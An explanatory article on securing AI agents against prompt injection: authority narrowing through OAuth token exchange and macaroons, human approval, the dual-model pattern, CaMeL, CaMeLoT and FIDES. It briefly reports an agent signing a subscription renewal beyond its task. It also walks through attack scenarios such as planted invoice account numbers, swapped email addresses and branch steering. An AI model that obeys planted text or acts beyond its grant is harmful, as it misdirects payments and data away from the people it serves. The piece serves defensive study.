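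Separate identities take work to maintain. Microsoft says that setting up an agent with its own Teams and Exchange resources takes 10 to 15 minutes, and that a company's directory has a default quota of 300,000 entries. If every agent session had a new identity, a company with 100,000 employees would fill that quota in a day with three short sessions per person. Microsoft considers separate identities suitable for agents that run for days, but not for an agent that helps somebody for five minutes.

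An agent's identity and its authority can come from different sources. The payer can appear in the logs under its own name while holding only a small part of the employee's rights, for one task. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) calls this delegation rather than impersonation, and describes a demonstration in which the software computes an agent's permissions as an intersection.

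### Authority that can only shrink

Let U be the set of actions the employee may take, and let G₁, G₂ and so on be the grants that each party in the chain makes to the next. The authority at step n is

Aₙ = U ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

where ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common. Each step intersects the authority so far with one more grant. The result can be the same as before or smaller, but it can't include anything that was missing at the previous step.

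Suppose the employee may pay any of 40 approved suppliers, up to $10,000 per payment, and wants the assistant to pay this week's invoices from suppliers A, B and C. Intersecting two lists keeps the names on both, and intersecting two payment limits keeps the lower one.

| Step | What the grant at this step covers | Authority that results |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's own rights | 40 suppliers, up to $10,000 per payment | 40 suppliers, up to $10,000 per payment |
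| Employee to orchestrator | A, B and C, one payment each, up to $5,000 | A, B and C, one payment each, up to $5,000 |
| Orchestrator to payer | B and D, up to $8,000 | B, one payment, up to $5,000 |

The orchestrator grants the payer more authority than it should, perhaps because of a planted instruction. The payer still can't pay Supplier D, because the employee never included it, and the limit stays at $5,000.

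This stops the thief only if the list pairs each supplier with an account number. If it held only names, an order to pay supplier B at the thief's account would pass. The agents must also be unable to edit the list, since otherwise the planted text could get the orchestrator to change supplier B's account number and then order the payment.

The rule also needs a grant for the particular task. Intersecting the user's rights with only the agent's standing permissions would have done little to protect the ServiceNow administrator. An administrator can do almost anything, so the record-managing agent would have kept nearly all its permissions, including permission to read the restricted ticket. A grant limited to reading one ticket and setting its category would have prevented the leak.

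Some work needs rights that the user lacks. Hardy's compiler had to write to a statistics file that no user could access, and strict intersection would have stopped it from keeping statistics. In the office, the payer connects to the bank with a key that the employee never holds. The payer can keep a separate authority for such purposes, as long as its code never uses that authority to do something the employee didn't allow. The employee's right in the table is a right to order payments, and the payer uses the bank key only to carry out orders that fall within that right.

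### The wrong payment that stays within the limit

Fixed accounts and limits stop the thief's invoice, but they don't stop a dishonest supplier from overcharging. Suppose supplier B did $480 of work and sends an invoice for $4,800. The supplier is on the list, the account is correct and the amount is below the limit, so every check passes and the company loses $4,320. To catch this, the code would need to compare the invoice with a purchase order or some other record of what the company ordered that the supplier didn't write.

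OpenAI gives an example with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but renewal means signing a contract, which was never part of the agent's task. A payment limit wouldn't prevent this, so the grant must also specify the kind of action allowed, such as settling an invoice for goods the company has received.

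Narrowing still limits the damage. If planted text controlled every choice the orchestrator made, the worst result under the grant in the table would be three $5,000 payments, or $15,000 in total, all to real suppliers whom the company could ask for a refund. With the employee's full rights, one payment to each supplier could reach $400,000, and nothing would prevent a second round. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the largest harm an agent can complete before anyone else has to make a decision. A developer can work it out without guessing what an attacker will write.

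The ceiling depends on someone fixing the grants before outside text can influence them. In the table, the employee chose suppliers A, B and C. If the employee had only asked the assistant to pay whatever was due, the orchestrator would have drawn up the list from the mail, and the senders could have influenced it.

### What OAuth records about a chain of agents

Most companies would build such grants on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a person connect one online service to another without sharing a password. An authorisation server checks the person's consent and issues an access token, which the program then presents to the service it needs to access.

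RFC 8693, published in 2020, adds token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. The orchestrator could send the authorisation server the employee's token and proof of its own identity, and receive a token for calling the payer. That token's "sub" field names the employee, and its "act" field names the orchestrator as the current actor. When the payer exchanges it for a token to use at the bank, the new token's "act" field names the payer and contains a nested field naming the orchestrator.

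The standard also allows impersonation, where the new token names only the employee. *AI Agent Identity*, by Zitadel, which sells identity software, recommends always recording the agent too, so that a log can show who acted. It acknowledges that this is its own design position and that the protocol doesn't require it.

RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to permit less than the old one, so the table's rule holds only if the authorisation server applies it. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that permissions often fail to narrow from one agent to the next. The RFC also leaves revocation to the developer, and cancelling the employee's token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it. OpenAI advises security teams to plan separately for stopping a task and revoking its token, because stopping the task may leave a valid token in circulation and revoking the token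 may leave work running.

The nested names also don't show where a value came from, and this gap matters more for planted instructions. They record who called whom, which in the office is the employee, the orchestrator and the payer. The reader isn't listed because it only returned a report, so a bank that examined the whole chain would find three trusted parties and no trace of the stranger who supplied the account number. Even if a suspicious agent did appear earlier in the chain, RFC 8693 requires the recipient to base its decision on the current actor and to treat earlier ones as information only. A system that has to trace a value's source needs provenance tags as well as delegation records.

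Ordinary OAuth permissions are also coarse, often a single word such as "payments". Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension, replaces that word with a structured description, which in the standard's example includes the payment amount and the recipient's account. Each service still has to define the fields it understands. In its August post, NIST recommends looking at this extension and at Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development. Transaction Tokens would pass the details of a grant along a chain of people and agents and help narrow the grant along the way.

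### Tokens for one recipient, and the agent protocols

A token can name the one service that should accept it, called its audience. If planted text tricked the reader into sending its mail token to a stranger, the stranger couldn't use it at the bank but could still use it at the mail server, because most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

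The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, builds on these rules. Its November 2025 authorisation text requires a program to name the server it wants a token for, and requires the server to reject tokens meant for anyone else. A server that needs to call a further service must obtain a separate token and may not forward the one it received. Without that ban, a payment tool could pass the employee's token straight to the bank, which couldn't tell that a tool was involved. But authorisation is optional in MCP. The text also sets no rule for how the rights in the separate token should relate to the employee's, so a tool can follow every rule and still call the bank with far more power than the employee has.

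In Google's A2A protocol, each agent publishes a card describing its skills and the login methods it accepts. The calling agent gets credentials outside the protocol. The receiving agent checks them on each request, then applies whatever authorisation rules its developer wrote. An orchestrator can meet A2A's requirements by proving only its own identity, so the employee's limits reach the payer only if the developers on both sides have agreed on a way to send them.

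### Tokens that the holder can restrict

With token exchange, the holder must call the authorisation server each time it narrows a token's permissions. But some capability tokens let the holder narrow them without contacting anyone. Macaroons, which Google researchers published in 2014, do this with HMAC, a keyed hash function whose output nobody can compute without the key or use to recover the key.

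The bank issues a macaroon by computing a signature s₀ = HMAC(K, id) from a secret key K and an identifier. To add a restriction c₁, such as "supplier B only", the orchestrator computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and gives the payer c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. The payer can add its own restriction the same way, but it can't remove c₁, because that would require s₀. The bank knows K, so it can repeat the calculation and then check that the payment meets every restriction. Because all the restrictions must hold, the token's authority is the intersection from the table.

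The bank and the agents still have to agree on what a restriction such as "supplier B only" means. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token with no record of who added which restriction, and it doesn't prevent the orchestrator from choosing the wrong restriction because of something it read.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* argues against capping how many times holders may pass on a token. Some designers favor a cap because each handover adds risk, but it can lead developers to share more authority than necessary. Suppose a program has a token that lets it query and change a database, and the token has reached the cap. The program needs to run a query through a partly trusted tool, but it can't issue a query-only token because that would count as another handover. Its developer may then give the tool the full token, which also lets the tool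 change the database. A cap also breaks working systems when a partner adds a step nobody knew about. These are strong reasons not to use a cap to control agents' authority, though limiting the length of a chain can still help stop runaway jobs.

All these schemes have to turn a narrowed token into credentials that an outside service will accept, a problem Red Hat calls the last mile. If the bank's interface accepts only a single company-wide key, the token's restrictions don't carry past the payer. The company then has to enforce the supplier list with its own code in front of the key.

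### What NIST and the developers ask for

NIST has opened a project on these questions but hasn't settled them. In February, the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out the problem. NIST (2026) asked for comments on the standards that organisations use to identify and authorise agents, how they audit those agents, and how they limit prompt injection. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By mid-November NIST had published a summary of the responses and was still collecting comments to decide the project's scope, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's new name for AI).

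Fisher and Galluzzo are more definite in the August post. They want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, and to use short-lived tokens that cover a narrow task and a single recipient. They say the means to issue such tokens already exist. They are less confident about consumers, who often give an agent their password, because the company the agent logs in to may then be unable to tell it from the customer.

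Security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents in spring 2026, as Token Security's *CISA Releases Guidance to Help Organizations Secure Agentic AI* (2026) reports. Enterprise Security Tech describes a scenario from the guidance in which a compromised agent with too many permissions approves payments while the audit logs look legitimate. This scenario is close to the office assistant's problem. The agencies recommend giving every agent a distinct identity and narrow privileges.

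Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduces a framework with three tiers, Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, so that organisations can choose controls that match their experience and the risk. It recommends permissions that cover one task at a time. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber explains another of the framework's principles, "least agency", as giving an agent as little access and freedom to decide as its task allows. For example, an agent that needs facts from a database would get a fixed query form instead of being able to write any query.

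The office assistant could apply least agency by changing the payer's tool. The tool could accept only the number of an approved invoice, instead of an amount and an account number, and ordinary code would look up the supplier's account in the company's records. The tool would then have no input for the thief's account number. This takes less work to implement than most of the protocol mechanisms, and it works even if every agent accepts the invoice as genuine.

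Hardt (2026), in *Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, judges the framework by one of its own tests, whether a control makes an attack impossible or only tedious. A short-lived bearer token fails because a thief can use it until it expires. Hardt also objects that the framework mostly authorises an agent to use a tool, when a useful grant would let the agent move "at most $3,000, to this payee, once, before Friday". Hardt was an editor of OAuth 2.0 and is using the criticism to promote a newer protocol, AAuth, but the point about grants is right. The point about bearer tokens concerns stolen credentials, which the thief with the invoice doesn't need.

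### Approvals that people give by habit

When a request goes beyond what a grant covers, the code can prompt a person to approve it. If that person holds the right in question, the approval starts a new chain from their rights, so it doesn't break the rule that authority only shrinks. OpenAI advises making such grants temporary instead of permanently widening the agent's access.

People get used to approving requests. Fisher and Galluzzo compare the problem to an attack on login systems in which an intruder who has someone's password sends approval requests to their phone until the person taps "yes" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often trains its user to do the same, even without an attacker. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn about elicitation, an MCP feature that lets agents ask the user for missing information in the middle of a task. A manipulated agent might ask for a password,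 and a user who has answered its last ten questions may well type it in.

Suppose the office pays 200 invoices a week, and four of them go to accounts that aren't on file. Approving every payment at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes, though only those four deserve real attention. If the code requires approval only for the four new accounts and the employee spends ten minutes phoning each supplier, the work takes 40 minutes and the checks are much better. However, nobody would then look at supplier B's $4,800 invoice. A second threshold, for invoices much larger than the supplier's usual ones, would catch some of these but interrupt the employee a few more times.

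Resilient Cyber's account of the Anthropic framework classes human approval as a soft boundary, one that depends on the agent's cooperation, and advises against relying on soft boundaries alone. Approval is soft when a system prompt tells the agent to ask first, because an attacker can plant text that persuades the agent not to ask. If code outside the model holds a payment until someone approves it, the agent can't skip the step, but the person may approve the payment without checking it carefully.

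How well human approval works depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for powerful tools in Now Assist, in which an administrator reviews each action before it happens. But an administrator who has asked an agent to categorise a ticket expects it to update that ticket, so a prompt showing only the tool's name and the ticket number would look normal even if the agent were pasting in the contents of someone else's ticket. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination. For a payment, that means the amount, the account number and whether the company has paid that account before. The approval should be valid only for those exact values, so that no agent can change the account afterwards.

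## Planning before reading: the dual-model pattern and CaMeL

An agent can also plan all its steps before it reads any untrusted text. An instruction hidden in an invoice then can't add a step, whether or not anyone recognises it as an attack. Willison proposed this design in 2023 as the dual-model pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended it in 2025 with a system called CaMeL, because an agent following a fixed plan can still send money to the wrong account.

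### One model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) splits an assistant into two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Willison expects planted text may take control of this model at any moment.

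A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between the privileged and quarantined models. Suppose an employee requests a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and notifies the privileged model only that $VAR2 is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2. The privileged model handles only the variable names and doesn't read the email or the summary.

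Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model sorts an email into a fixed set of categories, such as "invoice", "complaint" or "other", the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of those words and then show it to the privileged model. Text planted in the email may still cause a wrong choice, but the answer can't contain an instruction.

Any other output from the quarantined model is as untrusted as the email, even after several models have rewritten it. A developer who adds a feature that passes some of this text to the privileged model loses the protection. Partly for this reason, Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, but he knew of no better option at the time.

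### The right step with the wrong address

The CaMeL paper describes a gap in the pattern, which Willison (2025) explains with the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker even though every step runs as planned.

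The pattern therefore protects the control flow but not the data flow. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of such designs, also finds that planted text can't add a tool call but can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. In one of its examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply to an email, and the plan sends the reply.

### How CaMeL runs a plan

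CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", adds a record of where each value came from and a check before each tool call. It works in these steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. According to Willison, CaMeL's authors chose Python because language models already write it well.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model as if it were a function, and can require an answer of a particular type, such as an email address.
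3. The interpreter attaches a provenance tag to every value. A value computed from other values inherits their history.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy check, a small Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags. It allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

The CaMeL paper calls the tags capabilities. Unlike a capability token, which grants a right to use something, a tag only describes a value, and the policy decides what the system may do with that value.

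Parts of a single item can have different tags. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar event that only the user and the invitees may read. Its description is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if somebody else did. One of CaMeL's policies for a banking test lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source.

The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a smaller model on the user's computer can read the mail. The company that supplies the privileged model then sees the request but none of the mail.

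### Three lines that send Bob a message

Nikolaou and colleagues give a three-line plan. The table shows what each line does and what the interpreter tracks about its result.

| Line | Action | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the messages in a channel called "general" | Anyone who can post in the channel |
| 2 | Have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address | The messages from line 1 |
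| 3 | Send a direct message about a 3pm meeting to that address | Text from the plan, address from line 2 |

Suppose someone posts a message telling the assistant to send the channel's history to a stranger. The privileged model has already written the program and never sees the post. The quarantined model reads it and may try to follow it, but it can't send anything, and line 2 accepts only an email address. Line 3 then sends the message about the meeting and the program ends, without any step added by the attacker.

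The attacker could post a false address for Bob instead. The quarantined model may well return that address, and because it has the right format, line 3 would then send the message to the attacker. Leaking a meeting time would do little harm, but the same program could be sending a contract.

A policy that requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source prevents this. The address is tagged as coming from the channel, so the interpreter stops before line 3 or asks the user to approve the address. The policy would also block Bob's real address if the program had found it in the channel. A better plan would look Bob up in the company directory.

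The office assistant's bank payments work the same way. The program fetches the invoices, has the quarantined model extract the details, and makes the payments. It has no line that could mail out the customer list. The thief's account number reaches the payment line, but it is tagged as coming from an invoice, so a policy that accepts only accounts from the company's supplier records blocks it.

The program could look up the account in those records instead of reading it from the invoice. It would still need the supplier's name from the invoice, so an attacker could plant text that changes which known supplier gets the money. A policy that rejected everything influenced by outside text would therefore block all payments. The company would probably accept the remaining risk, since a real supplier can return a mistaken payment, but whoever writes the policy has to make that decision.

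### Attacks on the plan's own choices

Programs usually contain conditions, and outside text can affect which branch the interpreter takes. Suppose the plan pays overdue invoices immediately and the others on their due date. A supplier who writes "overdue" on a new invoice gets paid early. The plan already included the payment, so the interpreter still follows only the control flow that the privileged model wrote. Researchers call this branch steering.

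Branch steering is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that such an agent can't know in advance what will appear on the screen, so its plan needs many branches, and an attacker may find a harmful one among them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence called COBRA, which fixes in advance what each branch may do with data. None of the 1,259 attacks that COBRA was meant to stop succeeded, but the same tests included another 53 attacks of kinds it doesn't cover. The agents completed every task when they weren't under attack, and 79 percent when they were.

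Conditions also create a gap in CaMeL's tags. Suppose the program sets a variable called "hold" to false, then changes it to true if the quarantined model reports that an invoice is disputed. If planted text makes the quarantined model report no dispute, the interpreter skips the change, and "hold" keeps its original value and trusted tag even though an outsider determined the outcome. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this flaw in CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits it. An interpreter could close the gap by tagging every variable that either branch might change, but more values would then count as untrusted and the policies would block more legitimate work.

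A blocked request can still reveal private information. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an attacker who sees the arguments of a blocked request may learn what was in the private notes, while one who sees only the name of the blocked tool learns nothing about them. Developers should therefore keep the arguments out of any error message that an outsider might read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's creators demonstrated two other leaks in their own system, one of which uses errors that the attacker triggers.

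### Checking the whole plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call as the program runs. If a plan reads 50 files and then attempts a forbidden payment, CaMeL detects the problem only after the plan has read the files. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, checks the complete plan before any tool runs, and CaMeL's own checks still apply afterwards.

CaMeLoT maps every point the program can reach and every path between those points. The plan for Bob's message has five points: a start, one for each of its three lines, and an end. A program called a model checker then tests every path against a list of rules.

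Each value on the map has one of four trust levels. From most to least trusted, they are:

- "trusted", for values written into the program itself
- "user", for values taken from the user's request
- "untrusted", for results from outside tools
- "qllm", for anything the quarantined model produced

A new value takes the lowest level among the values it depends on. Bob's address therefore has the level "qllm", and the plan breaks the rule that direct messages go only to trusted recipients. The model checker returns the path to the violation, and the privileged model uses it to revise the plan. No tool has run yet, so the feedback can't contain text that an attacker planted in a tool's results.

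The rules can also cover the order of events. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT on an agent that handles security alerts and can isolate a computer from the network. One rule requires approval before isolation. In simplified notation:

AG(isolate ⇒ approved)

AG means "at every point on every path", so the plan may never reach an isolation step without an earlier approval step. Another rule concerns tickets, the records that the agent opens for each incident:

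AG(ticket opened ⇒ AF(ticket resolved or escalated))

AF means "eventually, on every path". CaMeL has no natural way to state this rule, because a forgotten ticket doesn't involve a forbidden tool call. The office could use a similar rule to make sure every payment on hold eventually reaches an employee. Both rules only require certain steps to be in the plan. The model checker can't check whether the approver will review the request carefully.

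In a test with seven unsafe plans for the security agent, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison is weak evidence of how often either system would prevent harm, because the researchers wrote most of the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

A comparison on AgentDojo, the benchmark that CaMeL's authors used, is more informative. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies there. Most of the others depend on facts that are available only while the program runs, such as who can read a shared file. The researchers then gave both systems the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the plans and no attacks present. Both systems failed 22 tasks because the plans didn't do what the user wanted. These are the results for the other 75:

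| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems completed the task | 42 |
| Both blocked it | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT completed it | 9 |
| Only CaMeL completed it | 7 |

The systems agreed on 59 of the 75 requests, including 17 that both blocked. The requests were legitimate, so blocking them hurt the user even when both systems agreed. Some of the plans may have been riskier than the tasks required, and in practice a system could ask for approval instead of blocking the request.

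CaMeLoT probably failed most of the seven tasks that only CaMeL completed because of false alarms. It treats a value as untrusted whenever it can't determine the value's origin in advance, such as a calendar description whose author isn't yet known. Six of the seven tasks were in the office-software tests, where such values are common. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a false alarm usually requires only one revision of the plan. They disabled nearly all revisions for this comparison, so it doesn't show how many of the seven tasks CaMeLoT could have completed with a revision.

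A plan can also satisfy every security rule by doing nothing, so CaMeLoT has an optional stage in which a model extracts the required actions from the user's request and ordinary code turns them into rules. The model identified exactly the right actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. In the other 12, a rule could be missing or wrong, so a plan could pass this stage without doing what the user asked.

### When another agent carries out a step

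An orchestrator that uses CaMeL can call another agent as it would call any tool. The interpreter tags and stores the agent's reply, and the orchestrator's privileged model never reads the reply.

Sending an order is harder because the other agent needs an instruction to plan from. Boundary laundering can occur at this step even if every agent runs CaMeL, so multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately.

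A typed request is safer still for routine work. The orchestrator could send the payer only an operation name ("pay invoice") and an invoice number. The restricted payment tool needs nothing else, so no model has to interpret the request. Planted text might still lead to the wrong invoice number, but it can't add an instruction because the field accepts only a number.

A system can also restrict a sub-agent's replies to a particular type. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), as summarised by Willison, gives the example of an agent that has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounting department. A separate sub-agent examines each file and answers only yes or no. Text planted in a file could get that file included by mistake, but it couldn't change where the invoices go.

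Types also help with mistakes that don't come from an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues observed that when a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the orchestrator's fixed plan continued unchanged. For example, a reader that couldn't open October's invoices might send September's, and the office would pay them twice. If the reply had a field for the period it covers, the plan could compare that period with the one requested.

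However, developers can define types only for requests they expect. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, consider free-form communication essential to the range of tasks that agents can handle. A payment agent has only a few operations, so it loses little by giving up free-form messages. A research assistant that has to explain an unfamiliar problem to a specialist agent would lose much more, so separate channels for instructions and data suit that work better.

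Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also depends on every agent taking orders from one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to extend it to agents that work as equals or communicate through a shared message board, where it may be unclear who counts as the user.

### What a fixed plan can't do

Some tasks can't be planned before reading. If an employee asks the assistant to carry out the instructions in a client's email, the privileged model can't know the steps without seeing the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* accepts that the dual-model pattern has no solution for such tasks. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues more broadly that fixing the plan in advance sacrifices the flexibility that makes agents useful.

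Many tasks that seem to need this flexibility can do without it. An assistant that adds meeting requests to a calendar can use a fixed plan in which the quarantined model decides whether an email is a meeting request and extracts the date, and the program adds the event if so. An outsider can still put a false meeting in the calendar, but this is usually a minor nuisance. When the consequences are more serious, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* objects that the attacker can then try to deceive the user, who may also tire of the extra requests. The paper considers it an open problem which of these tasks can be secured. FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, instead lets the planning model read untrusted text and then restricts what it may do.

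The loss of flexibility also lowers benchmark scores. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with defences of this kind complete up to 30 percent fewer AgentDojo tasks. The paper argues that the comparison is unfair, because it counts a task as failed if the secure agent would need a person's approval, while the undefended agent acts without asking. Real products do request approval, and GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, does so for any tool that does more than read. A system with tags can skip the request whenever its policy shows that an action is safe. The paper's argument is a good one for agents that take serious actions, but it doesn't apply to tasks that a fixed plan can't complete at all.

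Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. The four AgentDojo settings required 28 policies, plus rules for tagging the results of 46 other functions. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to describe the exact format of every tool's output, since a privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, still finds Amazon's permission settings difficult and doubts that ordinary users could manage such policies. He hopes for well-chosen defaults. These are realistic for a tool like the payer, because a company already has rules about whom it pays, but much less realistic for a general assistant that people connect to whatever services they like.

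Planted text can also cause a wrong answer without breaking any policy. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a contract, and text planted in the contract makes the quarantined model leave out a penalty clause. The program displays the summary as planned and the employee signs. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm from what the system prevents. Willison adds that planted text could persuade users to copy private information and paste it into an attacker's website. An interface could mark the summary as the work of a model that read an outside document, which would at least give the employee a reason to check the original before signing.

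### Use by late 2026

Companies have adopted parts of these designs, but there is little evidence of complete versions in everyday use. The security company Sophos wrote around May 2026 that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed, and that none of the mainstream programming agents it named, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. Sophos was recommending other measures, so it had some reason to stress the lack of adoption.

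In Google's Chrome browser, a second model approves or rejects each action the browser's agent proposes (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). This model receives only a description of the action and no web content. Parker says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this separation. But the main planning model still reads web pages before deciding what to do, so a sentence planted in a page can influence the plan, and the protection depends on the second model rejecting any harmful action that results.

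Microsoft has gone further with FIDES by making it available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced in May 2026. The company has also built prototypes with GitHub's command-line programming agent and with MCP. The announcement doesn't show how many developers have switched FIDES on, and it states that most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a handwritten list of permitted actions.

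CaMeL's research code is public, and Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT on it. Sequrity AI's *Single-LLM vs. Dual-LLM Agents* presents both designs in the documentation for a commercial product, which is weak evidence that anyone has deployed it. A company wanting its office assistant to plan before reading could start from CaMeL's code or Microsoft's toolkit, but it would still have to write the payment policies itself.

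## Labelling data and checking each action: FIDES

CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program before any mail arrives, so it can't handle tasks whose steps it can't predict. FIDES, a design from Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time and read text written by outsiders. Ordinary code tracks what the model has read and blocks any action that would be unsafe as a result.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, the Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System. It uses information-flow control, a technique dating from the 1970s that labels data and restricts where data with each label may go.

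### Two labels and a rule for combining them

Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). The company's supplier records would be trusted and secret, while a price list from a stranger's website would be untrusted and public.

The labels have an order, from less to more restrictive:

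T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H

The sign ⊑ means "at most as restrictive as". A program can safely treat trusted data as untrusted, or public data as secret. The reverse would let an outsider influence the company's actions or read its secrets.

When a program combines data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of the originals, so T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H. If an agent compares the supplier records with the price list, the label of the comparison is

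(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

This is more restrictive than the label of either source. An outsider may have influenced the comparison, and it may also reveal the company's records.

A confidentiality label can instead list the people who may read the data, and the join is then the intersection of the lists. Suppose the employee, the manager and the accountant may read one file, and the manager, the accountant and the auditor may read another. Only the manager and the accountant may read a summary of both. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written to a file, and the join is then the union of the lists, because any of those people could have influenced the summary.

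Labels are harder to track precisely through a language model than through ordinary code. The result of adding two numbers depends only on those numbers, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used. FIDES therefore gives a model's output the join of the labels on everything in its context, the text that the model receives. Once one untrusted sentence enters a long conversation, everything the model writes afterwards is labelled untrusted. Some researchers try to work out which messages influenced an answer so that they can give it a less restrictive label. Costa and colleagues leave this out for simplicity.

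### Why reading an invoice blocks the payment

Suppose a single agent does the office assistant's whole job. Its planner decides the next step by sending the conversation to a model and receiving a proposed tool call. The simplest version, which Costa and colleagues call the basic planner, adds every tool result to the conversation.

| Step | Integrity of the planner's context |
|---|---|
| The employee asks the agent to pay this week's invoices | Trusted |
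| The planner calls the mail tool | Trusted |
| The tool returns the thief's invoice | Untrusted |
| The model proposes a payment | Untrusted, so the policy check denies it |

One FIDES policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the planner chose it in a trusted context. Another protects secrets by letting a tool send data only to people whom the data's label allows to read it. This second policy wouldn't prevent an injection by itself, because planted text could still determine the planner's action, but it would limit who could receive the data.

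For most tools that send messages, the researchers' tests allowed a call that met either policy. An employee could therefore deliberately send a confidential file to an outside accountant, but planted text couldn't cause the same disclosure.

The check would also block a payment to an honest supplier, because the supplier's invoice comes from outside too. In banking tests with GPT-4o, the basic planner completed 98.8 percent of ordinary tasks without policy checks and 37.5 percent with them.

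The agent can still take harmless actions after reading the invoice. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies this idea to sub-agents. Unlike the model that reads untrusted text in the dual-model pattern, which has no tools, a sub-agent keeps its tools, but labels restrict its later calls. If it reads a page from a suspicious website, it can no longer write to a destination that accepts only data from the user.

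### Hiding results in variables

FIDES makes payments possible by keeping the invoice out of the planner's context. When a tool returns a result, ordinary code compares the label on each field with the label on the context. If the field's label is more restrictive, the code stores the field's value in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner might see an email's date, which the mail server supplied, but only variable names for its subject and body.

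Hiding only these fields protects the context as well as hiding the whole result, and it lets the planner see the rest. As in the dual-model pattern, the planner can pass a variable to a later tool call without seeing its value. The value keeps its own label, so a policy can set separate rules for the decision to call a tool and for each value passed to it. For a message, the policy could require a trusted recipient but allow text from a web search.

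For a payment, this distinction determines whether the thief gets the money. The decision to pay is trusted because the planner never reads the invoice, but the account number is untrusted because the quarantined model extracts it from the invoice.

Costa and colleagues describe a policy that requires both the decision and all the values to be trusted, which would block this payment. But the policy their tests use for the payment tool checks only the decision, so it would let the thief's account number through. None of the attacks in the tests exploited this gap, but it would remain if a developer used the test policies for a real bank account.

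### Answers in a fixed format

Requiring trusted values would stop the thief, but the office still needs a way to use information from an invoice without giving the invoice's author much influence.

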